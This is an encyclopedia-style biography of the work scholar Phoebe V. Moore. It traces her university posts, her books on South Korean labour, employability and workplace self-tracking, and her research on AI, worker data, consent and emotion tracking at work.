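# Phoebe V. Moore: academic career, books and policy work on technology at work

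## Education, university posts and visiting fellowships

Phoebe V. Moore is a social scientist who studies how technology changes work. Since May 2022 she has been Professor of Management and the Futures of Work at the University of Essex in England. Her early research was on labour politics in South Korea. She then studied wearable trackers in offices and, more recently, managers' use of artificial intelligence (AI). She also advises trade unions, European Union bodies and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards.

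Moore trained in international political economy (IPE), the study of how states, markets and social classes shape one another across borders. A researcher in the field might study what happens to factory workers when their government borrows from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Much of Moore's later writing concerns the quantified self, the practice of recording one's own body, mood or activity as data, often with a wearable device. She is interested in what changes when an employer provides the device, compared with, for example, a runner choosing to count steps on a wristband. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline work, as when an app decides which courier gets the next delivery.

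### Degrees and the Manchester fellowship

Moore took a first degree in sociology at the University of Texas at Austin, with minors in Spanish and in racial and ethnic relations, according to a University of Essex career profile. The profile does not date any of her degrees. The first firm date in her career is 1997, when she was living in South Korea during the East Asian economic crisis. She has written about work and workers' struggles ever since, according to her author note in *Problems in protections for working data subjects* (2022). South Korean unemployment rose from 2 per cent in 1995 to 8.4 per cent in 1999, according to figures Moore cites in *Revolutions from above*, a 2005 article in *Capital & Class*. From 1998, the IMF guided a restructuring of the country's economy.

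Moore earned her master's degree in Asia Pacific international relations at the International University of Japan in Niigata. A Monbusho scholarship, which the Japanese education ministry awards to foreign students, paid for the degree. Without the year of the degree, it is hard to be sure whether she studied in Japan before or after her stay in Korea.

Moore then won a funded studentship for a PhD at the University of Nottingham, with a thesis on globalisation and the governance of labour that centred on South Korea. The University of Essex gives the discipline as international political economy (IPE), but two older author notes have "PhD International Relations". One appeared in a 2011 journal symposium on her second book, *The International Political Economy of Work and Employability*, and the other in the paperback of her first, *Globalisation and Labour Struggle in Asia* (2012). International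 relations is the better name for the degree, since these notes are closer to it in time and Moore wrote the first herself. IPE was the branch of international relations in which she worked, and the opening chapter of the Korea book names both in its title, "Why 'IR'? Why Gramscian 'IPE'?"

The doctorate was probably complete by 2004, because Moore held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Manchester in 2004–2005. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's public funder of social science, paid for the fellowship. In the acknowledgements to *Revolutions from above*, Moore thanks the ESRC for the time to work on the article and researchers in Seoul for their help during trips there between 1999 and 2005.

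Essex dates the start of Moore's writing on digitalisation to these Manchester years, but her publications suggest it came somewhat later. Her articles from 2005 and 2006 are about worker training and employability. The earliest piece on digital work listed on Middlesex University's *Dr Phoebe Moore* page is a 2009 article, written with Paul Taylor, about people who write software in online communities. Moore's own summary of her research phases gives the same order, with worker education in 2005–2007 and online production in 2009 and 2011.

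### From a politics department to a business school

The Essex profile omits some seventeen years between the Manchester fellowship and the 2022 chair. Moore spent much of that time at three other universities. The dates for those posts come from author notes, university repositories and event listings, so some of the dates below are only the years in which a source places her at a given university.

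| University | Title | Department | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salford | Lecturer in International Relations and International Political Economy | School of English, Sociology, Politics and Contemporary History | In post in 2011, probably by January 2009; start and end unknown |
| Middlesex | Senior Lecturer in International Relations | Law and Social Sciences | In post in August and October 2017; start and end unknown |
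| Leicester | Associate Professor of Political Economy and Technology (also "of the Futures of Work") | School of Business | In post in autumn 2018; start and end unknown |
| Essex | Professor of Management and the Futures of Work | Essex Business School, Management and Marketing group | 2 May 2022 to the present |

The earliest hint of Moore's arrival at Salford is in the university's repository, where the record for the first edition of *Globalisation and labour struggle in Asia* (2007) has a deposit date of January 2009. Universities mostly deposit the work of their own staff. The University of Lincoln's repository holds a copy of the 2005 article, so Moore may also have worked there, but this is weak evidence, and none of the author notes from her Salford years mentions a job there.

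While at Salford, Moore convened the International Political Economy Group of the British International Studies Association (BISA), the professional body for international relations in Britain. The group is older than the association. Its first convenor was Susan Strange, who was also a key figure in BISA's growth, according to a BISA history that draws on the recollections of Moore and other past convenors. The group runs workshops, panels at the annual conference and a busy mailing list. Convenors are appointed, and BISA's *About International Political Economy (IPEG)* page lists Moore after Stuart Shields and before Alex Nunn, without years. Moore was then well inside the British IPE establishment, and nothing about her job suggested a move to a management department.

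In the 2005 article, Moore wrote that workers are the "fuel and fire" of economic development, yet scholars of international political economy (IPE) had studied them less than any other group. She repeated the complaint in a 2012 article in *International Politics*, titled "Where is the study of work in critical IPE?" A political economist who thinks the field neglects work will eventually read, and write for, the people who do study it, many of whom are in business schools.

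Moore's job title at Middlesex University in London was still in international relations, but sources differ on the department's name. The university lists Moore among past staff under Law and Social Sciences. *Dr Phoebe Veronice Moore*, a page for the Battle of Ideas, a London debating festival held in October 2017, gives "law and politics department". When Moore (2017), in *All posts by Phoebe Moore*, invited readers of the Progress in Political Economy blog to a conference that same month, the address was the School of Law. These appear to be different names for one department that covered both politics and law.

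The publications on the Middlesex list had meanwhile moved further than the title. One from 2016 is about the quantified self in the workplace. Another, from 2017, deals with the regulation of wellbeing at work and came out in *Employee Relations*, a journal for specialists in management and industrial relations. (The list needs some care. It also includes a 2003 review of communication training for staff who treat cancer patients, which is almost certainly by a different P. Moore.)

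Moore moved to the University of Leicester between late October 2017, when the festival still listed her at Middlesex, and autumn 2018, when a research institute in Berlin introduced her as an associate professor at Leicester's School of Business. This was her first post in a business school, and her title no longer included "international relations".

Sources differ on what replaced them. The Weizenbaum Institute's 2018 page *Dr. Phoebe V Moore* has "Political Economy and Technology", as does the bookseller's note on Alibris' *Phoebe Moore* page. *Phoebe V Moore*, a profile from the German media art organisation Werkleitz, has "Futures of Work". Most likely, the title changed during her time there. Alibris dates her most recent book to 2018 and Werkleitz dates the same book to 2019, which suggests that the Werkleitz note is later. Moore also kept the phrase "Futures of Work" in the title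 of her Essex chair.

### The Essex chair and an IPE journal

Moore joined the Management and Marketing group of the University of Essex's business school on 2 May 2022, according to the university's *Professor Phoebe Moore* page, which lists the appointment as running to "present". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Phoebe V. Moore* page, which dates from February 2026 or later, also lists her at Essex in 2026.

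An earlier version of the University of Essex's *Professor Phoebe Moore* page lists three courses under Moore's name: International Business Environment, Business and International Development, and International Management. These courses connect the two halves of Moore's career. Although the students are taking business degrees, the courses cover governments, markets and poorer countries' place in the world economy, which are familiar subjects for someone with an IPE doctorate.

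Moore co-directs the Centre for Commons, Organising, Values, Equalities and Resilience (COVER), a research centre at Essex. Within it she founded a group for critical studies of AI and digitalisation, and she runs a seminar series called AI Rights and Wrongs. In 2024 the university gave her a grant to widen the centre's contacts outside academia. She also directs the business school's international research partnerships and founded an observatory that compares governments' policies on AI at work. Her current research projects include EyeWarn, funded by Britain's Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, and FemLab@AI, funded by the Cariplo Foundation in Italy. Outside the university, she is a senior fellow of the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research institute.

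Moore stayed active in IPE as her career moved towards management. She is the founding editor of *Global Political Economy*, a journal from Bristol University Press. In January 2022, a few months before the management chair began, she was on a panel of journal editors who took questions from early-career researchers, according to the programme for BISA's *2021/22 IPEG Workshop* (2022). The panel also included editors from *New Political Economy* and the *Review of International Political Economy*. By autumn 2025 she was co-editor in chief of *Global Political Economy* with Mònica Clua-Losada, according to the journal's Bluesky account. Essex gives 2026 as the end of Moore's editorship.

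### Visiting fellowships

Moore spent the autumn of 2018 as a research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which studies digital technology and society. There Moore studied AI at work, particularly how human resources departments use dashboards, which show managers data about their staff in one place, and how trade unions were responding to AI. The institute describes the approach as Marxist. This approach holds that ideas of human intelligence and reason are not fixed, and that the rise of AI has to be understood in the context of capitalism.

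Sources differ on where in Berlin Moore held the fellowship. The text of the Weizenbaum Institute's page places Moore in a research group on "The Internet Policy Field", but the position line below it lists group 18, "Quantification and Social Regulation". The second fits the project better and is the institute's formal entry for the post. The Alibris note mentions neither group and describes Moore as a fellow of the Social Science Center Berlin (WZB). This is probably the same stay under another name, since the WZB is one of the bodies behind the Weizenbaum Institute.

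In 2021 Moore was a visiting research fellow at ZeMKI, the University of Bremen's centre for media, communication and information research. The centre published Moore's working paper *Problems in protections for working data subjects* in June 2022. EU data protection law uses the term "data subject" for the identifiable person whom personal data is about, and Moore asks whether this category serves workers well when it treats them no differently from consumers or citizens. A chapter with the same title followed in 2023 in the *Handbook of Research on the Global Political Economy of Work*. By June 2022 Moore had moved to Essex and was also a senior research fellow in the ILO's research department.

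In autumn 2025, Moore held the Otto Mønsted Visiting Professorship at Copenhagen Business School, in the law unit of its Department of Business, Humanities and Law. She taught on a course about datafication (the conversion of everyday activity into data) and gave seminars on technical standards for AI and on her work with trade unions. While there, she also developed a theory of digitalised consent, which is relevant to her next book, *Consent Machines*.

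Since February 2026 Moore has been a research associate of the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department, while keeping her chair at Essex. She is working with Mark Graham, Rafael Grohmann and Jonas Valente to link their research with the Essex observatory. The institute also mentions a project in preparation on the emotional side of content moderation (checking what people post online) and on the influence of machines on teaching in the global south.

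## Research on South Korean labour, employability and self-tracking at work

Moore is the sole author of three books, on vocational training in South Korea, employability policy and the tracking of workers with wearable devices. In each, someone in authority plans to change how people work and needs them to go along with it, and Moore asks whether the workers have really agreed.

### Why South Korea never became hegemonic

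*Globalisation and Labour Struggle in Asia* (2007) is about South Korea, which was also the subject of Moore's doctoral thesis. The book's theory comes from the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci, who used the word hegemony for rule that rests more on the consent of the ruled than on force. A ruling class has hegemony when other classes have come to treat its programme as their own.

Not every ruling class achieves this. In a passive revolution, elites push through large social change without mass participation. One way they deal with potential resistance is trasformismo, in which they make limited concessions to absorb opposition and prevent deeper change. Gramsci's example was Giovanni Giolitti, prime minister of Italy several times between 1892 and 1921, who used favours and sanctions to bind workers and industrialists into one urban bloc.

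In *Revolutions from above*, the 2005 article from her Manchester fellowship, Moore turns these ideas into two tests. A country is going through a passive revolution if its people have not agreed to the government's growth strategy, but the government presents it in progressive language and offers them small ways to take part. She applies the tests to Korean vocational training from 1948 to the early 2000s.

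The dictatorships easily meet both criteria. Park Chung-hee, who ruled until his assassination in 1979, described the economy in his first five-year plan as "guided capitalism". Skilled workers were scarce, so the government set out to train 8,000 people and soon raised the target to 10,000 over eighteen months. Every vocational school put up a slogan calling skilled workers the standard bearers of modernisation, although Koreans continued to respect academic graduates more. Moore counts such emotional appeals as trasformismo, because workers got praise for their part in the plan but no say in it. In 1975 the government ordered firms with more than 300 workers to train their own staff, but set up no way of checking whether they did.

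In 1987, mass protests forced the government to accept democratic reforms. Unions multiplied for two years, but the government went back to opposing them in the downturn of 1990–1992. In 1996, South Korea joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and passed eleven laws that, among other changes, made it easier to carry out mass layoffs and hire temporary staff. The employers' federation offered vocational training alongside these laws, but neither union federation took the offer seriously.

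The financial crisis came a year later, and the same exchange of job security for training became national policy. In September 1997 the state founded the Korea Research Institute for Vocational Education and Training (KRIVET), which wrote curricula to match the government's recovery plans. In law, vocational training became "vocational ability development training", and Moore points out that "ability" included a person's work ethic as well as concrete skills. Workers could draw employment insurance benefits if they enrolled "voluntarily" in a training programme.

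Moore cites a KRIVET survey from 2000, in which 47.4 per cent of people attending training were there because it was compulsory and 14.9 per cent had come voluntarily. She concludes that the state lacked workers' consent both under the dictators and after democratisation, and that South Korea had therefore never become hegemonic.

This argument is more convincing for the dictatorships than for the democracy. More than a third of the trainees fit neither category, and people can approve of a course they are required to take. Moore learned about the trainees largely through KRIVET, the institute in charge of the training, because her sources on training were interviews with its researchers and English-language publications.

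Moore also uses the word trasformismo broadly, applying it to nationalist speeches, a split in an opposition party, the reading lists that companies gave their employees, and the insurance scheme. If every concession is trasformismo, it is hard to say what a government could do that would count against the theory. Moore quotes Gramsci's answer, which is that in a hegemonic democracy people pass from the groups that are led into the group that leads. By that standard, it surely matters that Kim Dae-jung, an opposition politician in 1987, won the presidency ten years later. Moore mentions the election but does not weigh it as evidence.

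The book covers a longer period, starting with Japanese colonial rule, and combines historical analysis with semi-structured interviews. Its argument is also broader. Neo-Gramscian scholars, who apply Gramsci's ideas to world politics, had described the Pax Americana, the decades of American leadership after 1945, as a time of stable hegemony. Moore replies that South Korea industrialised in step with that world order without developing hegemony at home, and that global hegemony is fundamentally a myth. One country is weak evidence for a claim about the whole world, since American leadership could have rested on consent in Western Europe and on more coercive means in South Korea.

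Sezai Özçelik, who teaches international relations at Çankırı Karatekin University in Turkey, strongly recommended the book in a review for the *Journal of Global Analysis*, praising the interviews and the choice of a country outside the rich core of the world economy. Özçelik criticised Moore for not comparing South Korea with a similar country, such as Turkey. This is fair, and a comparison would have helped with the claim about global hegemony. (Moore did co-write a chapter on Turkey for a 2009 collection that she also co-edited.) Özçelik also objected that the book leaves out the 2008 financial crisis, but it came out on 29 June 2007.

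### Employability and unpaid software

After the Korean crisis, the government expected people who had lost their jobs to make themselves "employable". In *The International Political Economy of Work and Employability* (2010), Moore traces this idea through employment and education policy in three places. She argues that elites decide what makes a person worth hiring, and that policy then leaves workers to meet that standard on their own.

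The reasoning behind such policies is roughly that changing technology makes skills outdated, so workers must keep learning throughout their lives and manage that learning themselves. On this view, someone without a job must lack the right skills and needs another course. Each step sounds reasonable, but the argument treats unemployment as a fault in the unemployed person and leaves out how many jobs there are and who cut them. In Korea, Moore had already noticed that "flexibility" meant lifelong learning for skilled workers and job loss for others. In the 2010 book she connects the knowledge economy with the rise of a transnational "precariat", a class of people in insecure work.

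Moore's criticism of these policies is stronger as an objection to how governments assign blame than as a case against training itself. A defender could reply that training helps some people find work, and that offering none would be no kinder.

Moore looked for an alternative in peer-to-peer production, where people make software together in online communities, often without pay or a boss. She and Paul Taylor questioned how free such work was in their 2009 *Capital & Class* article, "Exploitation of the self in community-based software production: workers' freedoms or firm foundations?" The word "firm" is a pun, because a programmer who gives code away may be free of managers, yet a firm can still build a business on the code.

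Moore also talked to digital workers at the Fab Lab, a workshop in Manchester, and heard mostly about stress and overwork. "Play? At the moment it is all work," one told her. She dates these conversations to the early 2000s, though another worker's complaint about "the economic recession" would fit 2008 or later better.

### The quantified self in the workplace

An employable worker is expected to manage herself, and a tracking wristband gives her data for doing so. Moore was writing about self-tracking by 2015, and in 2016 she and Andrew Robinson published "The quantified self: what counts in the neoliberal workplace" in *New Media & Society*. Moore later cited this article for the argument that tracking makes workers permanently visible to managers, who can then reach even the everyday contact between colleagues where resistance tends to start. *Regulating wellbeing in the brave new quantified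 workplace* (2017), a conceptual paper Moore wrote with Lukasz Piwek, sets out ethical problems with wearables in company wellness schemes. It contains no field data, though Piwek also worked with Moore on her field study.

The third book, *The Quantified Self in Precarity*, brought this work together. Moore announced it in August 2017 as the result of about four years' work, and it was out by September. Routledge gave it a 2018 copyright date, and the University of Essex dates it to 2019.

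Moore starts from scientific management, the early twentieth-century movement in which Frederick Taylor and the Gilbreths studied workers' physical movements to make them more efficient. Employers now also want workers to be "agile", meaning ready for constant change, and can measure things Taylor could not, such as mood, fatigue and stress. Moore calls this "unseen labour", which includes the effort a courier makes to stay calm with a rude customer. *Quantified Precarity*, a short summary of her argument, describes emotions as something management is now trying to capture. Moore also objects that managers treat data as neutral and rank it above their own assessment of a person's work.

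The book's summary on the New Books Network, a podcast platform, makes the stronger claim that quantification leads to high staff turnover, stress and anxiety. A case in Moore's *E(a)ffective Precarity, Control and Resistance in the Digitalised Workplace* (2019) shows how this might happen. Ingrid (not her real name) had worked in a British warehouse for 11 years when, in February 2016, managers required everyone on the floor to wear a scanner on the hand. They said it would identify people who made mistakes so that those people could get help. It also recorded each person's productivity and breaks. Some months later managers warned that they were about to dismiss one of the temporary staff, and everybody sped up. The managers then dismissed two or three people, partly on the basis of the data. Ingrid thought one of them was lazy and the other two were very good.

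Workers can also use tracking to challenge their employers. Moore describes a project worker without a fixed contract who logged his own hours to prove that his employer was underpaying him. In this case, who chose to use the device and who gets to see the results matter more than the device.

### The Rotterdam study

Moore's most detailed evidence comes from an office where employees could decline to be tracked, unlike in Ingrid's warehouse. The company was a multinational based in Rotterdam, according to the University of Essex's *Counting what counts* (2026). It was absorbing a smaller firm of real estate and work design consultants, which suggested and led the tracking project. All the participants had worked at the smaller firm before the merger.

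Moore had a British Academy/Leverhulme grant for a project called "Agility, Work and the Quantified Self". The tracking ran in 2015–2016, and Moore held the grant's final event on 13 October 2017, as she announced on the Progress in Political Economy blog, so Essex's date of 2019 for the study cannot be right. She wrote about the study in a 2018 article in *Body & Society*, "Tracking Affective Labour for Agility in the Quantified Workplace", in a book chapter with Piwek and Ian Roper, and in the 2019 chapter that includes Ingrid's story.

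*The Quantified Workplace* (Moore, Piwek and Roper, 2018) reports that the company used tracking to help manage a reorganisation, which was unusual. Warehouses normally track workers to raise productivity, and offices do it as part of wellness schemes. The project manager told Moore that he wanted to help staff adapt to agile working and to see how the transition affected their stress, wellbeing and "wellbilling", the revenue each employee brought in.

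The company offered up to 50 employees a Fitbit Charge HR, a wristband that records steps and heart rate. About 35 accepted, but some ordered sizes that never arrived, and about 25 took part at some point during the year. A data analyst hired by the company set up a personal dashboard for each participant, along with RescueTime, a program that logs how people spend their time on a computer. On working days, participants received an email asking them to rate their productivity, wellbeing and stress. They also filled in surveys, and Moore interviewed them at several stages.

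Participants' interest faded quickly. The average number of steps recorded fell by 30 per cent within three months, 50 per cent within six and 75 per cent by the end. Between the third and eighth months, the perception that the project had changed people's behaviour fell by 48 per cent. One participant decided it was better to change "based on your feelings rather than a device". Meanwhile, comments expressing concern about what personal data managers could see rose from three in the first interviews to 21 in the final round.

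Moore calls the falling numbers "explicit resistance". Some of it was, since she found people who had left because of privacy or corporate surveillance. But the numbers would also fall if people stopped wearing their wristbands out of boredom. Other participants seem to have wanted more from the project. One hoped for a more intelligent device, and another was frustrated at filling in ratings without hearing whether they were good. Requests for coaching and support rose during the year, as did responses in favour of setting goals. These complaints about a disappointing product are hard to reconcile with the idea of a workforce resisting control.

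The privacy survey has a different weakness, which is that it measured employees' attitudes with statements about consumers, a group that Moore would later take care to distinguish from workers. In the first round, 66 per cent agreed that consumers had lost all control over how companies collect and use personal information, and 62 per cent disagreed that most businesses handle such information properly.

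The study had 25 participants, so each one accounts for four percentage points and the exact percentages mean little. All were volunteers from one profession in one firm. There was no comparison group, and the merger was going on throughout, so Moore could not separate the effects of tracking from the effects of having a new employer. She also could not tell whether the project had met its own aims, because the company did not give her its data on whether more active employees billed more. The study therefore cannot establish how common such reactions are, or whether tracking causes stress or makes people leave their jobs.

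The study is still useful as a counterexample to a promise vendors might make, that staff will embrace tracking if the devices are free and participation is voluntary. This firm met both conditions, and its own consultants had proposed the idea, but most of the activity had disappeared within a year. The study also shows that people can become more worried about privacy as they get to know a tracking scheme, which is a problem for any employer who treats a form signed on the first day as lasting consent.

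It is less clear how free the choice was. John Danaher, a lecturer at the National University of Ireland, Galway, asked Moore on the Philosophical Disquisitions podcast in September 2017 whether workplace self-tracking can ever be truly voluntary. In Rotterdam, people evidently felt able to refuse the wristband or stop wearing it. But the company was interested in how much money each of them brought in, and it was going through a merger, when few people want to look uncooperative.

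### Reception

Reviewers quickly took up Moore's third book, *The Quantified Self in Precarity*. In *Information, Communication & Society*, the sociologist David Beer called it "stinging in its analysis and demanding in its outlook", but added that much remained to be explored. Routledge quotes his review on its page for the book, so the selection is favourable. The page also quotes praise from Btihaj Ajana, which is better read as a colleague's endorsement than as an independent review because she edited the collection containing Moore's chapter with Piwek and Roper. Deborah Brewis also reviewed the book for the journal *Organization* in *Affective (re)capture* (2019), whose subtitle refers to "locating solidarity" under agile management.

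*Beyond Repression* (Elisabetta Brighi, 2019) criticised Moore's argument about solidarity. It responded to the chapter with the Dutch figures, which shares much of its argument with the book. Brighi thought the chapter timely and rich in evidence about how employers monitor feelings. But Moore had written that insecure workers repress their emotions to get through the day, and Brighi found repression too simple an explanation. Workers under constant measurement may believe both that they alone are responsible for their success and that they are disposable. People who blame themselves in this way are unlikely to organise against an employer.

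Brighi also doubted that Moore's examples of resistance amounted to the "real alternative" that the chapter calls for. The Rotterdam results support this doubt, since participants took off their wristbands one at a time, for different reasons, and Moore reports no collective demand. London's bicycle couriers made the clearest gains in the chapter. They formed a union branch and won pay rises of 20 to 30 per cent at three large companies, according to Mags Dewhurst, the courier who chaired the union.

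## Writing on artificial intelligence, emotion tracking and workers' consent

Since 2018 Moore has written mainly about AI at work, often with co-authors. She argues that employers use it to gain control over workers, who are rarely free to refuse. Participants in her Rotterdam study rated their own stress, but newer software estimates stress from a worker's voice or heart rate and passes the result to a manager or to a program that plans shifts.

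### The collaborative books

Moore edited *Humans and Machines at Work* (2018) with Martin Upchurch and Xanthe Whittaker. Its central claim is that employers use new machines to watch and speed up the workers they keep, as well as replacing others. Much of the public debate at the time was about how many jobs robots would destroy.

Moore and Jamie Woodcock took this argument further in *Augmented Exploitation* (2021). Their title is a reply to software vendors who describe a worker with an AI tool as "augmented", meaning able to do more. Exploitation, in Marx's sense, means that an employer keeps part of the value that workers create. If a tool lets someone serve twice as many customers for the same wage, the employer gets the benefit.

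Moore's chapter "AI trainers: Who is the smart worker today?" is about the people who make AI work. As Moore explains in *Workers' right to the subject* (2023), contact centre staff match images with words, and developers use the results as training data. Some systems look automatic only because these workers are out of sight.

The *Handbook of Research on the Global Political Economy of Work* (2023), which Moore edited with Maurizio Atzeni, Dario Azzellini, Alessandra Mezzadri and Ursula Apitzsch, has a wider subject. In their introduction, the editors discuss what work is and include unpaid and informal work as well as waged jobs. By that definition, a study of the world economy that covers only employees misses much of the labour that keeps it going.

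All three books are collections. They can show that a practice exists in several kinds of workplace, but not how common it is.

Moore and Simon Joyce also wrote a 2020 article on platform work, "Black box or hidden abode?", according to the University of Essex. A black box is a system whose workings outsiders cannot see. The "hidden abode" is Marx's name for the workplace, which he considered the true source of profit. The title suggests that people studying a delivery app should look at the employment relationship as well as the code.

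### AI as a mirror

In 2020, *Capital & Class* published a group of articles on machines and measurement. Moore wrote "The mirror for (artificial) intelligence in capitalism" alone and "The search for (artificial) intelligence, in capitalism" with Frank Engster, a German philosopher. Moore, Engster and Kendra Briken wrote the introduction together.

Moore uses the image of a mirror to ask whether AI imitates humans, as most people assume, or humans imitate AI. Moore argues, roughly, that engineers who want to build an intelligent machine take their idea of intelligence from people, but can use only the parts that they can turn into rules or numbers. When the machine does well at those parts, observers start to treat them as the whole of intelligence. On this account, employers then judge workers against a machine that reflects a small part of what people do.

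Moore holds that the idea of intelligence changes with what a society can measure and finds useful. In the 1950s many AI researchers thought of intelligence as reasoning with symbols, as in proving a theorem, whereas most current systems learn patterns from large amounts of data. Quick mental arithmetic impressed people more before the pocket calculator. On this view, the abilities that count in a capitalist economy are the ones employers can measure and profit from.

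The historical step is sound, but a change in how people define intelligence doesn't change what a machine can do. Thermometers still work even though people's idea of temperature has changed, and a program that finds a tumour on a scan has found it under any definition of intelligence. The mirror is therefore more useful as a warning about which abilities employers reward than as a claim about what machines can do.

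Moore's best evidence for the last step, in which a picture of some workers becomes a standard for all of them, comes from food delivery. The fastest riders produce data that a platform can use to set the pace for everyone, including riders who cannot safely go that fast. But this example can be explained without a theory of intelligence, and the link to capitalism is weaker than Moore suggests, because a state-run postal service could set its targets in the same way. The important questions are who sets the target and what happens to people who miss it.

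The mirror metaphor also applies to who is blamed for decisions. Moore writes that companies have sometimes made workers redundant on the mere suggestion that an algorithm was behind the decision. A manager who treats the software as a superior intelligence has less need to justify the redundancies.

### One legal category for buyers and workers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, classes everyone as a data subject, including both the person who buys soap online and the worker who packs it in the warehouse. Moore argues in the 2022 working paper and in *Workers' right to the subject* that the law should not treat these two as if they were in the same position. The buyer can go to another shop, but the packer needs the wage and may lose it by refusing to wear a scanner.

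Consent is one of the grounds on which an organisation may collect personal data, but a person can consent only if they know what is going on and are able to say no. Moore interviewed a small sample of workers for a European Parliament study, and none had heard from their employer what data it would collect or why.

Moore draws on the French philosopher Frédéric Lordon, who argues that companies lead employees to want what the company wants, so that obedience feels like a free choice. She rejects the conclusion that such employees are not autonomous, but sees them as limited because the employer's data increasingly determines who they can be at work.

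Moore's "right to the subject" is the right to form one's own identity instead of receiving it from a profile. She illustrates the opposite with an example from the French philosopher Louis Althusser, in which a police officer shouts "hey, you there!" in the street and the person becomes a suspect, whether or not they have done anything. An employer's profile can do the same to a worker, who may never find out that the software has marked them as a risk. Some companies, for example, have used heat maps to infer who might belong to a union.

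Moore accepts that people have always labelled one another, and every manager has to form some opinion of the staff. She doesn't say where a normal appraisal ends and a harmful profile begins, which makes the right to the subject harder to use. Her examples suggest that the worst profiles are secret and leave the worker no way to reply.

She also compares consumers and workers in a set of tables. In them, workers face loss of livelihood, exploitation and "psychosocial violence", but consumers do not. This distinction is too sharp, since Moore herself mentions people who cannot get a loan because of a profile. The individual entries are her judgements and are not backed by data. The entry for whether workers can consent is a question mark in the 2022 version and "No" by 2023.

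### The same score at both ends of a phone call

Suppose a phone company runs software that analyses calls and scores each speaker's frustration from 0 to 100. On one call, the customer and the call-centre worker both score 80. Under the GDPR, both people are data subjects and their scores are personal data.

The customer's score might prompt the software to offer her a discount or transfer her to a senior employee. She could also be treated worse if the company decides angry customers are not worth keeping, but she can hang up and find another supplier.

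The worker cannot hang up. A program may average his scores from that day's calls and use the result to decide his shifts, pay or performance rating. The Institute for the Future of Work (2024) lists all three as decisions such systems can make automatically. Boyd and Andalibi (2023) quote a patent that goes further, in which an employer could use the information to lay off underperforming employees and promote those with a positive attitude towards customers. An abusive caller might push the worker's score up even if the worker has done nothing wrong. The worker therefore has good reason to sound cheerful whatever he feels, the kind of effort Moore had earlier called "unseen labour".

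The scores and the legal category are the same, but the company can do different things with each score, and each person would face different consequences for refusing.

### What EU guidance already provides

EU regulators know that employees are in a weak position. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, advised in 2020 that employees can freely consent only in exceptional circumstances, when refusing would have no adverse consequences. For most data processing at work, employers should rely on one of the GDPR's five other legal bases. For instance, a company can rely on the employment contract to keep the bank details it needs to pay its staff. The GDPR also allows member states to add their own rules for employment.

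Moore quotes this guidance and concludes that workers are worse off because they have only five criteria left to defend themselves. This is backwards, because the six legal bases are reasons an employer can give for using data, and the employer loses one of them when regulators rule out consent.

Moore's argument is still relevant because the guidance ends the pretence that workers agreed but leaves them just as dependent on their employer. An employer that relies on "legitimate interests" has to weigh those interests against the worker's rights, but it does not need the worker's agreement. The worker can object, although objecting may be as risky as refusing consent.

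She also points out that data about one person affects others. In her chapter for the 2023 handbook, Moore takes up a distinction by the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. "Propertarian" reformers want people to own their data, and "dignitarian" reformers want stronger fundamental rights. Neither approach would do much for the slower delivery riders. A fast rider could own her data and share it quite freely, and the platform could still use it to raise the pace for everyone else. (Moore calls the GDPR propertarian, which is doubtful. It gives people rights over data about them but does not make them its owners.)

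This is a reason to decide such matters collectively, and Moore suggests that data protection officers, who oversee an organisation's compliance, should seek agreement from unions or works councils as well as from individuals. She writes that the GDPR requires such an officer in any organisation with more than 25 employees, but the regulation has no such threshold. The duty depends mostly on the kind and amount of data an organisation handles. She also favours German labour law, which gives employees' representatives a say in company decisions. She wants data law to distinguish more finely between types of data subject, but admits that she has no immediate solution for how to rewrite it.

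The EU has since done roughly what Moore asked in the case of the phone call. Its AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban protects the call-centre worker but not the customer, and it does not apply in Britain, where Moore next studied the technology.

### Algorithmic affect management

Affective computing is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to make computers recognise or display human emotions. *Data on our minds* (2024) examines what happens when employers adopt it. Moore wrote the report for the Institute for the Future of Work with Gwendolin Barnard, Anna Thomas, Gemma Milne and Jerome Minney.

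They use the term algorithmic affect management for systems that connect inferences about workers' emotions and behaviour to management software. A sensor measures something physical, such as heart rate. A program then infers a mental state, such as stress, and the management software responds, perhaps by changing the person's tasks.

The devices include earbuds that measure stress and wristbands that track muscle fatigue, according to Trust for London's *Data on our minds*, a summary of the report. Some have clear uses, such as warning that a driver is tired, which could prevent a crash. One company learned how its employees' social habits related to their productivity and bought furniture to encourage those habits.

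The weak point of emotion tracking is inferring emotion from physical signs, since a heart can beat faster because of an angry customer or a flight of stairs. People's bodies react differently to the same emotion, and people often feel things without showing them, as Trust for London notes. A system may also learn racial or gender stereotypes from its training data and so be less accurate on one group's faces than another's.

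Moore and her co-authors drew on interviews and two surveys of 380 employees who had experienced emotion-tracking systems at work. Fewer than 10 per cent agreed that the systems had improved their health, safety or wellbeing, and around 45 per cent disagreed, according to Workplace Insight's *Emotion tracking tech in the workplace puts people’s wellbeing at risk*. Many also described pressure to work faster and meet tighter deadlines.

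These figures count against vendors' claims that emotion tracking is a wellness benefit, but they are weaker evidence that the systems harm people. Nearly half of the respondents took neither side, and the surveys recorded opinions rather than medical measurements. Demanding employers may also be more likely to buy such systems, in which case some of the stress existed before the systems were introduced.

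Personnel Today's *New warning over use of AI as emotional recognition arrives* mentions two of the report's British cases. In one, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition to check the attendance of leisure centre staff. In the other, eight railway stations tried out cameras that estimated passengers' emotions. Neither case shows a British employer managing staff by their emotions, though Personnel Today reports Moore as saying that certain companies in the UK had begun to use such technology.

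The report recommends that employers consult workers before introducing these systems, assess the likely effects and let people challenge the resulting decisions. It also proposes "neuro-rights", which would protect workers against excessive monitoring of their thoughts and feelings. The Institute for the Future of Work repeated this call in a newsletter the following summer.

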